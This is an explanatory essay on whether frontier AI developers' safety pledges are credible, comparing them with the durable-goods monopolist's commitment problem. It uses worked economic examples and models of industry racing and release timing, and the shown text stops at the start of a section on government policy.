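# Can AI developers credibly commit to future safety standards?

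## What AI safety pledges promise and what makes a promise credible

AI safety pledges are public promises by AI companies about how they will test, secure and, if necessary, hold back models more dangerous than today's. Most come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The first pledges were voluntary, and companies can usually rewrite the pledges they make. A company can publish a pledge with little sacrifice because the model it concerns does not exist yet. Once a model reaches the level of danger described in the pledge, the company has to pay for safeguards or delay a product while its rivals carry on. The sincerity of the people who made the pledge is therefore not enough to make it credible.

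### The main pledges since 2023

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release, partly with outside experts, and protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them can run it.) Two months later Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

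Also in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more companies signed later. Unlike the White House signatories, the Seoul signatories also promised, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set beforehand.

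### Inside a safety framework

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, called it an if-then commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development for as long as that takes. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Karnofsky saw the conditional form as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never, since the sceptics can agree to a promise they think will require little beyond testing. This broad appeal is an advantage, but it also means that some companies may have signed because they did not expect the promise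 to constrain them.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks companies had published by December 2025 and finds nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
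| Timing of tests | When and how often it tests for those abilities | 9 |
| Full elicitation | How testers avoid underestimating a model | 7 |
| Security of weights | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it would hold back a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 |
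| Accountability | Who, inside or outside the company, checks compliance | 12 |
| Updating | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

All twelve companies provided for revising their frameworks, but only eight stated when they would stop development. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic, one of the eight, has since dropped its promise to stop developing or releasing a model until the required safeguards are in place.

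OpenAI has since had to apply one of the cybersecurity rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework sets two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

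To assess whether a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and has the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get it to do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as trials by human experts. The group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold, using the test scores as evidence but not as the deciding factor.

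OpenAI requires a model at the High level to have security controls during development and safeguards against severe harm before release. A model at the Critical level needs those safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out safeguards for the Critical level. If a model reached that level, OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified some. The Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards suffice, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

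OpenAI applied the rule on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development, and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Karnofsky had suggested this kind of buffer, with safeguards starting once tests suggest that a capability is near.

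Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI attributed the pause to the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it announced the release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity (*Safety overview*, 2026).

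So the threshold did trigger an expensive response. The halt was partial because work that met the new controls could continue. Whether that satisfies the words "halt further development" depends on when the Critical standard had been specified, and OpenAI was responsible for specifying it.

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its own requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. A competitor clause like this makes the strength of one company's promise depend partly on the conduct of another.

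### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect the promiser to keep even when breaking it would be advantageous. Suppose a restaurant owner asks her cooks in June to give up their August holidays, and promises each of them a bonus in December. The plan is good for her in June because it gets her through the season, but by December the cooks have done the work and the bonus is only an expense. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that is best for the planner when she announces it is no longer best when she has to carry it out.

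The owner may have meant to pay. But cooks who think ahead to December will see that she will be tempted not to, and if they take their holidays after all, she loses the season's business because she had no way to make a believable promise.

She can fix this by limiting her later options. If in June she pays the bonuses into a solicitor's account for release to the cooks in December, she can no longer keep the money. If she instead writes the bonuses into the cooks' contracts, she can still keep the money, but she risks an expensive lawsuit. Both arrangements are commitment devices, which remove one of the promiser's later options or make it less attractive.

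Publishing a framework is a weak way to make a promise credible. It puts some pressure on a company to keep its word, because a retreat would be visible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's public safety goals as a "forcing function" for work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities, but states that they are "not hard commitments". The people who made the promise also control its wording. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the board. The trust is the closest thing here to an outside enforcer, but the policy gives it no veto over changes.

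### Kept, broken, revised or lapsed

A company can keep a pledge, break it, openly revise it, or quietly let it lapse. In public debate, people tend to class pledges only as kept or broken.

Anthropic (2026) records a kept pledge in its log of policy updates. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and in February 2026 it published the report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also admits in the log that it broke its policy in 2024 by finishing a round of tests three days after the required three-month interval ended. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic judged that it and a few other shortfalls posed minimal risk.

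Anthropic then lengthened the testing interval to six months in an open revision, meaning that it changed the pledge publicly and gave its reasons. From then on, testing after five months complied with the pledge. Revisions can also tighten a policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

A pledge lapses when its date or condition arrives, the company does nothing, and nobody announces that the promise is over. The Seoul commitments, which called for signatories to publish a framework by the French summit, may be an example. Twenty companies had signed by December 2025, ten months after that deadline, but METR counted twelve with a published framework, so at least eight signatories had not published one. Strictly, those companies broke their pledge when they missed the deadline, and "lapse" describes their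 silence afterwards. Some of them may have stopped building frontier models, which would have left them little to put in a framework.

These distinctions matter when reading a company's record, because a developer that rewrites every inconvenient promise before it falls due will never break one. For someone who relied on the old wording, the result is much the same as a breach, except that an open revision gives warning and perhaps a chance to object. Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, argue that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it will not follow in practice. This seems right as a point about honesty, but it does little for anyone who needed the original promise, and they acknowledge that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments since the company rewrote its policy.

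### Credible and adequate

A pledge is credible if the company is likely to keep it, and adequate if keeping it would make the company's models safe enough. A pledge can be one without being the other. A promise to publish a report twice a year may be entirely believable but do little to contain a dangerous model. Few people would believe a promise to stop all development until no foreign state could steal the weights, though keeping it might contain such a model very well.

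For each capability threshold, Anthropic's current policy lists what the company plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold concerns models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to create novel chemical or biological weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses, extended to more uses of its models. Its recommendation to the industry is stricter and would probably require security meant to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

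The newer, narrower promise is easier to believe because it requires less of Anthropic. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that the company would actually pause under the older, more demanding one. People will prefer the old version if they judge a framework only by its strictness, and the new one if they consider only whether the company will comply.

### Who acts on a pledge before it falls due

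People who rely on safety pledges have to act before they know whether the pledges will be kept. An engineer who joins a developer because it has promised to pause may give it years of work before finding out whether it will. A customer who builds a product on a developer's model, trusting that the safeguards will improve as the model's abilities grow, cannot quickly switch to another. Staff have some means of checking. OpenAI employees can request summaries of test results, and Anthropic undertakes to show its full risk reports to at least 200 of its own people. Customers mostly have to rely on what the companies publish.

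Lawmakers have also relied on pledges as a basis for laws. Karnofsky, in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, hoped that voluntary if-then commitments would serve as prototypes for regulation, and according to Williams and Freund, the company frameworks did become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies' own standards can still go beyond what the law requires, but those additional commitments remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach, including practices that no law yet requires. Legislators who trust such promises have less reason to write stricter rules, but a company can withdraw its promises quickly, and a new statute may take years.

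## Why a durable-goods monopolist cannot commit to its future price

The restaurant owner's problem closely resembles one in the theory of monopoly. A seller with no rivals and a long-lasting product would earn more if she could promise never to cut her price. But once she has made her first sales, she gains by cutting it, and her customers can predict this. Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, set out the problem in words. Economists have since worked out when it arises, how much it costs the seller and how she can escape it.

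### Coase's argument

*Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (McAfee and Wiseman, 2008) recounts Coase's example of a single owner of all the land in the United States. Suppose she finds the most profitable price and sells to everyone willing to pay it. The people who value land most then leave the market. She still has land, and the remaining people would pay something for it, though less than the first price. Cutting the price now doesn't reduce what she earned from earlier sales, because she has already collected that money. So she cuts the price, sells some more land, and faces the same choice again. The cuts stop only when the price reaches marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit.

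The keenest buyers can follow this reasoning too. If they expect a price cut soon, they will wait for it, because land lasts and a plot bought next month is nearly as good as one bought today. The owner is then competing with her own later sales, so she sells little at the high price and has to open with a lower one. She could try to avoid this by promising to hold her price, but after the first sales she would gain by breaking the promise.

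The argument depends on the good being durable. A baker with a local monopoly doesn't have this problem, because customers keep coming back for bread, and a price cut to attract new customers would also lower the price for existing ones.

### A two-period example

Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) reduces the problem to two periods, which is enough for a numerical example. Suppose a machine costs nothing to make and lasts two periods without wearing out, and nobody minds waiting for money or for the use of a machine. Customers' valuations of one period's use are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so demand in each period is P = 1 − Q, where Q is the share of customers who have a machine and P is what the least keen of them would pay to use it for that period.

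If the monopolist leases Q units, she collects Q(1 − Q) in each period. This is greatest at Q = 0.5, where the rent is 0.50 per unit and she earns 0.25 in each period, or 0.50 over the two periods.

If she sells, we can find her best plan by working backward from the second period. Suppose she has already sold q₁ machines. The remaining customers value a machine at less than 1 − q₁, so to sell q₂ more she must charge p₂ = 1 − q₁ − q₂. Her second-period revenue, q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂), is greatest when q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2, which makes the price (1 − q₁)/2 as well.

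In the first period, the least keen buyer she wants to attract values one period's use at 1 − q₁. By buying now instead of later he gets one extra period of use, so he will pay at most 1 − q₁ more than the price he expects next period. The highest first price she can charge is

p₁ = (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)/2 = 1.5(1 − q₁).

Her total revenue is then 1.5q₁(1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)²/4. Its slope, 1 − 2.5q₁, is zero at q₁ = 0.4, so she sells 0.4 at a price of 0.90 and then 0.3 at 0.30, and earns 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45. The buyer with a valuation of 0.6 gains 0.30 whether he buys at once (1.2 of use for 0.90) or waits (0.6 of use for 0.30), so he is indeed indifferent.

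A binding promise to sell 0.5 machines in the first period and none afterwards would restore the lost 0.05 of profit. The least keen buyer would value each period's use at 0.5 and have no later sale to wait for, so he would pay 1 for the two periods. The seller would earn 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, the same as from leasing.

But the promise has to be binding. After selling 0.5 machines at a price of 1, the seller could earn another 0.0625 by selling 0.25 more at a price of 0.25. Buyers who foresee this will pay only 0.75 at the start, and her total falls to 0.4375. That is less than she would earn by making no promise and selling only 0.4 machines in the first period.

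| Arrangement | First period | Second period | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leasing | 0.5 at a rent of 0.50 | 0.5 at a rent of 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sale with a binding promise | 0.5 at 1.00 | none | 0.50 |
| Sale without any promise | 0.4 at 0.90 | 0.3 at 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Sale with a promise nobody believes | 0.5 at 0.75 | 0.25 at 0.25 | 0.4375 |

The late sale earns the seller only 0.0625 but costs existing owners 0.125, because it lowers the second-period value of the 0.5 machines already sold from 0.50 to 0.25 each. In the first period, the seller bears this loss because buyers deduct it from what they offer. By the second period, the buyers have already paid, so the loss falls on them.

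### The Coase conjecture

The seller in the example loses a tenth of her profit even though she has only one opportunity to cut the price. The Coase conjecture holds that as the time between price changes shrinks towards zero, the opening price falls to marginal cost and the monopolist loses all of her profit, earning no more than a seller in a competitive market.

*Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985) describes a man selling mineral water at its source, who can pump it at no cost and change his price at will. He might lower the price so quickly that each customer buys in turn, paying nearly as much as the water is worth to them. Or customers might expect the price to reach its lowest point almost immediately, and wait.

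In a 1986 paper, Gul and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, buyers can keep the monopolist from charging a high price. The proof assumes that there are so many buyers that no single one can affect the price, that each wants one unit, and that no new buyers arrive. Unit costs are constant, the seller sets a new price in every period, and everyone prefers to receive money and goods sooner rather than later. Buyers' strategies are also stationary: whether a buyer accepts a price depends on that price and not on how the seller has behaved before.

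The exact result depends on the buyer who values the good least. If he values it at more than it costs to make, which economists call the "gap" case, the opening price falls to his valuation instead of to cost. In an example from Gul and colleagues, half the buyers value a good at 3 and half at 1, the good costs nothing to make, and a gain one period later is worth half as much as a gain now. The seller charges 2 and then 1. Buyers who value the good at 3 are willing to pay 2 now because they gain 1, and the gain of 2 they would get by waiting is also worth only 1 now. If the periods are so short that waiting one period reduces a gain's value by only 1%, the first price drops to 1.02. A seller who could commit would charge 3 and sell only to the buyers who value the good at 3.

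In the "no-gap" case, where some buyers value the good at barely more than its cost, the opening price falls towards cost as the seller becomes able to change her price more often. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, calculate how quickly it falls when valuations are spread evenly from zero to some maximum and the interest rate is 10% a year. A seller who could commit would charge half the maximum valuation. A seller who can change her price every week opens at 4.2% of the maximum, and one who can change it every day opens at 1.63%. With weekly changes, her profit is about a twelfth of what she would earn with commitment.

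### Making the seller bear the price cut

Leasing, the solution Coase himself proposed, works because the monopolist still owns the machines when she is tempted to expand output. In the two-period example, if she leases 0.75 machines instead of 0.5 in the second period, the rent falls to 0.25 on all of them, including those her first customers use, and her revenue drops from 0.25 to 0.1875. She now bears the loss that the owners would have borne after a sale, so she doesn't cut the rent. Waldman (2004) explains in *Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* that a monopolist who sells neglects the effect of later output on the value of units already sold, and that leasing removes this externality. She doesn't need to promise anything about future rents because her customers can see that a cut would lower her own revenue.

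However, Hart and Tirole showed in 1988 that the case for renting relies on anonymous buyers, and that renting may leave the seller worse off if the seller can recognise them (cited in Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2021, *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*). A customer who pays a high rent under his own name reveals that the machine is worth a lot to him, so he may refuse a high rent at first to avoid a higher one later.

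It is also doubtful whether real companies leased for Coase's reason. The best-known case is the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, which supplied more than three quarters of the American market for shoe machinery. In 1953 a federal court held that the company had broken antitrust law, largely because it refused to sell its most important machines and only leased them. In *The Leasing Monopolist*, Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1990) concede that Coase's theory gives monopolists a reason to lease, but they argue that monopoly pricing explains only a few details of United Shoe's policies and that most of the policies were efficient. Some economists have also used Coase's theory to explain why IBM rented out its business machines, but McAfee and Wiseman call the evidence for that scant.

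A most-favoured-customer clause makes a monopolist who sells rather than leases bear the cost of a price cut. It entitles early buyers to terms at least as good as those she offers later. Suppose the seller in the example sells 0.5 machines at a price of 1 and promises to refund her buyers the difference if the second-period price falls below 0.50, the value of one more period's use. If she then sells 0.25 more machines at 0.25, she takes in 0.0625 and owes 0.125 in refunds. Selling any other extra quantity would also lose her money. Waldman credits Butz with showing in 1990 that such clauses can solve the problem. Unlike with leasing, the buyers need a court or some other enforcer to make her pay the refunds.

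Coase's other two suggestions, as Wiley and colleagues report them, were to offer to buy the goods back at a set price and to make them less durable. If the seller had a standing offer to repurchase at 0.50, cutting her price to 0.25 would be ruinous, since every owner could return a machine for 0.50 and buy another for 0.25. Making the machine less durable brings its first buyers back to the market sooner, so the seller's position is closer to the baker's, but she may end up making a worse machine than she could have made at the same cost.

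### Limiting how fast the seller can sell

The Coase conjecture assumes that the monopolist can serve the whole market almost at once. McAfee and Wiseman point out that this takes capacity, such as a factory or, for the landowner, many sales agents. In their model, the seller decides in every period whether to add capacity, which may cost very little. She chooses to keep her capacity small even though nothing can force her to.

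When few buyers are left, the seller would use new capacity only briefly, so it would not repay even a very small cost. Before that, her ideal capacity shrinks as the remaining market shrinks, so if she started with the right amount, she never wants more. Buyers can work this out, so they expect prices to fall slowly, and the keen ones pay a high price early.

McAfee and Wiseman prove that when periods are short and the gap between cost and the lowest valuation is small, the seller earns at least 29.8% of the profit she could make with full commitment. This bound is the maximum of (1 − e^(−x)(1 + x))/x over positive x, and it holds for every demand curve that meets a standard regularity condition. With the straight-line demand of Bulow's example, she earns about 56%. At an interest rate of 5%, she then sells to only 1.86% of the market each year, so serving everyone would take more than fifty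 years. She earns less than the full monopoly profit because she has to wait for much of her money and eventually sells to people a committed monopolist would have turned away.

The Coase result holds only when capacity is free, and the seller keeps a substantial share of her profit if capacity costs anything at all. The conjecture therefore seems fragile as a prediction about actual markets, where selling faster nearly always costs something.

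### Reputation

The proof of the conjecture also assumed that buyers ignore the seller's past behaviour. *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* (Ausubel and Deneckere, 1989) drops that assumption and finds that, as the time between offers approaches zero, the seller can earn any profit from zero to the full monopoly profit in equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other will do.

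To earn close to the monopoly profit, the seller opens near the monopoly price and then lowers it very slowly. Buyers expect her to continue as long as she has never departed from this path. If she ever cuts faster, they conclude that she will behave as Coase predicted, and from then on they wait for prices close to cost. When she can change her price often, she would earn almost no profit after losing buyers' trust, so keeping to the slow path earns her more than cutting faster.

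The monopolist has to keep lowering her price. If she fixed it permanently, everyone willing to pay it would buy at once, and she would then have no future sales to lose by breaking her word. A slow decline keeps bringing in a few new buyers, and the income from them gives her a reason to protect her reputation.

The gap case has no such equilibrium. The market closes after a finite number of sales, and just before the last sale, the seller's reputation has no value to her. Buyers expect her to cut the price at that point, so her reputation has no value one step earlier either, and the same reasoning applies to every step back to the first sale.

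Even in the no-gap case, reputation only makes a good outcome possible. The theory is equally consistent with buyers who never believe the seller, and it doesn't predict which kind she will face. Still, Ausubel and colleagues think it wrong to exclude reputation by assumption, since the same assumption would rule out all punishment for past conduct in any repeated dealing. How much a reputation can achieve also depends on patience. *Sustainable Pricing in a Durable Goods Monopoly* (Sunakawa, 2012) finds that when people are less patient or prices change less often, the seller can sustain a price between the monopoly price and the one she would get without a reputation.

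### Contracts the seller may replace

Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes show that a contract can help a seller even if she can cancel it. In their model, the seller faces one buyer, whose valuation is either high or low and known only to him. In each period, she can keep the contract in force or replace it with a new one without his consent.

The contract works like a mediator who keeps the buyer's valuation secret from the seller. The buyer reports his valuation to the mediator at the start. If he reports a high valuation, he gets the good immediately at a discount with some probability, and if he reports a low one, he has to wait. In every later period, the mediator completes the sale with a fixed probability, the same for both types, at a price equal to the reported valuation. The early discount gives a high-value buyer a reason to report truthfully. If the first period passes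 without a sale, the seller thinks a low valuation is more likely than before, but she cannot be sure, and she learns nothing more by waiting longer.

Suppose the buyer's valuation is either 3 or 1, and after the first period the monopolist thinks the chance that it is 3 is one third. If she tears up the contract, she loses the mediator's information and can expect at most 1, whether she charges 1 and sells for certain or charges 3 and sells with probability one third. If she keeps the contract, she will receive 3 with probability one third and 1 otherwise, which is 5/3 on average. She is better off keeping it unless the delay reduces the value of that sum by more than 40%. Brzustowski and colleagues use a contract of this kind to prove that her profit stays above the low valuation by a fixed margin, however short the periods are.

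So a seller may keep a contract she is free to cancel if cancelling would destroy something she values, in this case information she does not hold herself. If she could copy the buyer's report before cancelling, she would have no reason to keep the contract. The result also depends on which contracts she can offer. Doval and Skreta show that when each contract lasts only one period, she can do no better than post prices, and the Coase conjecture holds again.

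### When there are only a few buyers

Every version of the conjecture with many buyers assumes that each buyer is too small to affect what the seller does. A buyer can therefore wait for the lower price without changing the seller's plans. *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand* (Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski, 1989) assumes a finite number of buyers instead, and shows that Coase's conclusion then fails. Bulow's finding that renting is always more profitable than selling also fails, as does Stokey's finding that a seller always does best by committing to her prices in advance.

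The seller in this model follows the Pacman strategy, which the Experimental Economics Center (2006) explains in its online handbook. She sets her price at the highest valuation among the remaining buyers and lowers it only when everyone with that valuation has bought. If one buyer values the good at 3 and another values it at 1, the price stays at 3 until the first buyer pays it, and then drops to 1. The first buyer gains nothing by waiting, because the price won't fall until he has bought. The seller is willing to hold out because she expects him to buy next period, and one period's delay costs her little. She earns almost 4, more than the 3 she would earn from the best single price.

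The plan requires the seller to know each valuation exactly and to notice when the relevant buyers have all bought, which McAfee and Wiseman consider unreasonable. The result still seriously limits Coase's argument. It suggests that the monopolist is weak partly because each buyer is insignificant, and that a seller with a handful of large customers may be able to hold her price without any commitment device.

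Waldman thinks time inconsistency is rare in pricing, because sellers can usually write contracts about future prices or build a reputation for holding them. He expects it to be much more common in decisions about research spending and new products. For instance, a monopolist may gain by launching an improved model that makes the machines she sold last year less valuable, and a contract that rules this out is far harder to write than one that guarantees a price.

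## Whether safety pledges have the same structure

The durable-goods monopolist and the AI developer both benefit from a promise soon after making it. The sacrifices needed to keep it come much later, when breaking the promise will not take that benefit away. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, applies this point to developers, arguing that even a company that wants to build AI safely cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards unless someone outside the company can enforce them.

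| | Monopolist | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Not to cut the price later | To add safeguards to a dangerous model or hold it back |
| Early benefit | First buyers pay more | Staff join, customers sign up, legislators hold off |
| Later temptation | Sell more units at a lower price | Carry on without the safeguards |
| Who bears the loss | Earlier buyers, whose machines lose value | People the model could harm, and those who relied on the promise |
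| What people do if they foresee this | Wait, or pay less at the start | Discount the promise |

In Bulow's example, the monopolist gained only half as much from the late sale as her earlier buyers lost. A developer may also gain less from dropping a safeguard than others lose, and may drop it anyway because others bear most of the loss.

### The keep-or-break condition

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that reaches a certain capability threshold without stronger safeguards, and one of its models has just reached that threshold. Keeping the promise costs C, which includes the safeguards, the delayed revenue and the ground lost to rivals.

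Breaking it has three costs. The developer loses reputation worth R. With probability p it pays a legal penalty L, so the expected penalty is pL. Breaking the promise also causes extra expected harm H, and the developer bears a share h of that harm, for instance through damages or a disaster that ruins its own business. Keeping the promise pays if

C ≤ R + pL + hH.

The early benefit does not appear in this condition because the developer has it whether it keeps or breaks the pledge. The monopolist ignores her earlier revenue for the same reason. Good intentions matter only if they change one of the terms. For example, a developer that cares about harm to others will act as if h were larger.

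R includes only the company's own loss of reputation. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers had stopped trusting safety commitments from any AI lab. Other companies therefore bore part of the damage, which a developer weighing its own interests would ignore.

Suppose, using invented figures in units of $100 million, that a believed promise brings the developer an early benefit B of 10, and that the probability q of the promise ever falling due is 0.25. If it does fall due, C is 24, R is 8, hH is 6 and pL is close to zero. Keeping the promise would then cost 24 and breaking it would cost about 14 (R + hH + pL), so the developer breaks it. The developer's prospects on the day it makes the promise are as follows.

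| Arrangement | Calculation | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | 10 − 0.25 × 24 | 4 |
| Believed promise, broken if it falls due | 10 − 0.25 × (8 + 6) | 6.5 |
| No promise, or one nobody believes | 0 − 0.25 × 6 | −1.5 |

The last value is negative because a developer without a credible promise still goes ahead with the dangerous model and bears its share of the harm. It loses no reputation, since nobody relied on its word.

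The developer would do best if people believed a promise that it later broke. But anyone who can estimate the costs will see that keeping the promise costs more than breaking it (24 versus 14) and expect a breach. The developer then gets no early benefit and is left with −1.5. A binding promise would make it better off by 5.5, or $550 million, so it has a selfish reason to want a commitment device.

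An expected legal penalty of 10, or $1 billion, would be just enough to make this promise worth keeping. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Even if the developer were certain to pay it, that fine would add only 0.01 to the cost of breaking the promise.

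The developer also has more reason to bind itself when the danger looks remote. With the other figures unchanged, a binding promise is better than none only if q is below 10/18, or about 56%. A company that waits until a dangerous model is probable may no longer want to be bound.

### People who cannot withhold payment

The monopolist's customers can protect themselves against a broken promise by paying less at the start, so she loses money if they doubt her. But many of the people an unsafe AI model could harm have never dealt with its developer, so they can't protect themselves by paying it less.

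Suppose the developer in the example bears a tenth of the harm, so that H is 60. Keeping the promise costs 24 and spares other people harm worth 54. But if the early benefit is 3 instead of 10, the developer gets −3 with a binding promise and −1.5 without one. It would refuse a commitment device, even though society would gain from it. Someone else would have to impose the duty or make the developer bear more of the harm.

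Ordinary liability can raise h only so far. An article in Lawfare attributes underinvestment in safety partly to the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a company could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Once the damage exceeds everything the company owns, further damage does not increase what the company can lose in court.

The public also has opposite interests in the two cases. *Coasian Dynamics with Set-Valued Allocative Efficiency* (2025) describes limited commitment as a check on monopoly power, so buyers have little reason to help the seller make her promise binding, whereas the public has a reason to help an AI developer commit to safety standards.

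### Pressure from rivals

Much of C for an AI developer comes from competitors, which Coase's monopolist does not have. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. It also cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with multi-year commitments. A pause is more expensive for a company that has to keep paying for computing power it cannot fully use.

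Rivals can also reduce H, because a developer prevents less harm by holding back if another company will soon release an equally dangerous model. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates this effect in a model of three competing labs, using a scenario in which catastrophe has a 75% probability if all three race. If one lab cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for the three together, the others reduce the share of computing power they use for such research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a common rule bound all three labs to that level, the probability would fall to 6%.

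Gan also calculates how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the cost of receiving profits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because the lab ignores the danger to its rivals' businesses, and 7.5 because it wants to win the commercial prize. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, a racing lab requires 1.7 points, still almost seven times as much as under a common rule.

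### A model of release timing

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) studies how rivalry affects voluntary pledges. Two companies each decide when to release a model that becomes better and safer with further work, though each extra month improves it less than the one before. The first to release wins more than half the market, and if they release together, they share it equally. Both companies prefer to earn money sooner, which gives them a reason not to wait.

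If two rival companies plan to release on the same day, either can gain by releasing slightly earlier, so the planned date gets earlier. This stops when a company would do just as well by letting its rival go first and releasing a better model later to a smaller share of the market. In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release gets 70% of the market and the interest rate is 10% per period. The rivals release after 0.38 periods, while a company with no rival would wait 2.40 periods and the best date for society is 2.64.

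Qi then lets each company announce an earliest release date. If the announcements are cheap talk, meaning they change nobody's payoff, the companies ignore them and still release at 0.38. If the pledges are credible, both companies can wait until 2.40. Qi counts a pledge as credible if others can observe a breach and the breach triggers a punishment. Cooperation is easier if the companies are patient and being first brings only a small advantage.

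Qi assumes the pledges are credible and does not explain where the punishment for breaking them would come from. Once the companies have made their pledges, the model rules out an earlier release. The keep-or-break condition shows how large the punishment would have to be. If both companies have pledged to wait until 2.40, one that releases just before then gets 70% of the market instead of 50%, so its profit rises by 40%. Its losses from reputation, penalties and harm must together at least equal that gain. In the proof, Qi considers a different breach, a return to 0.38, but with these numbers that would earn less than keeping the pledge.

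An earlier model by Han and co-authors in *Voluntary safety commitments* also relies on sanctions. Companies choose whether to make a safety pledge, but the pledge is binding, and peers or the government punish companies that break it. In this model, punishing all risky development, even by companies that made no pledge, can lead to socially unwanted outcomes.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, doesn't meet Qi's conditions. It provides for internal controls and outside audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties, doesn't require companies to publish the audit results and doesn't limit the speed of development.

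Qi's model also separates the damage caused by rivalry from the harm that even a company without rivals would ignore. In the numerical example, rivalry accounts for nearly all of society's loss, because an AI model released at 2.40 has become almost harmless. Rivalry plays a smaller role in Gan's model. In the 75% scenario, removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if the labs still ignore the danger to one another, but only 39% if they already take it into account. Estimates of how much of the problem comes from rivalry therefore depend heavily on what a model assumes about harm.

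### Government policy as a closer comparison

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) found time inconsistency where there was no monopoly profit to protect. They considered a government that pursues a goal everyone agrees on, while people act on the policies they expect.

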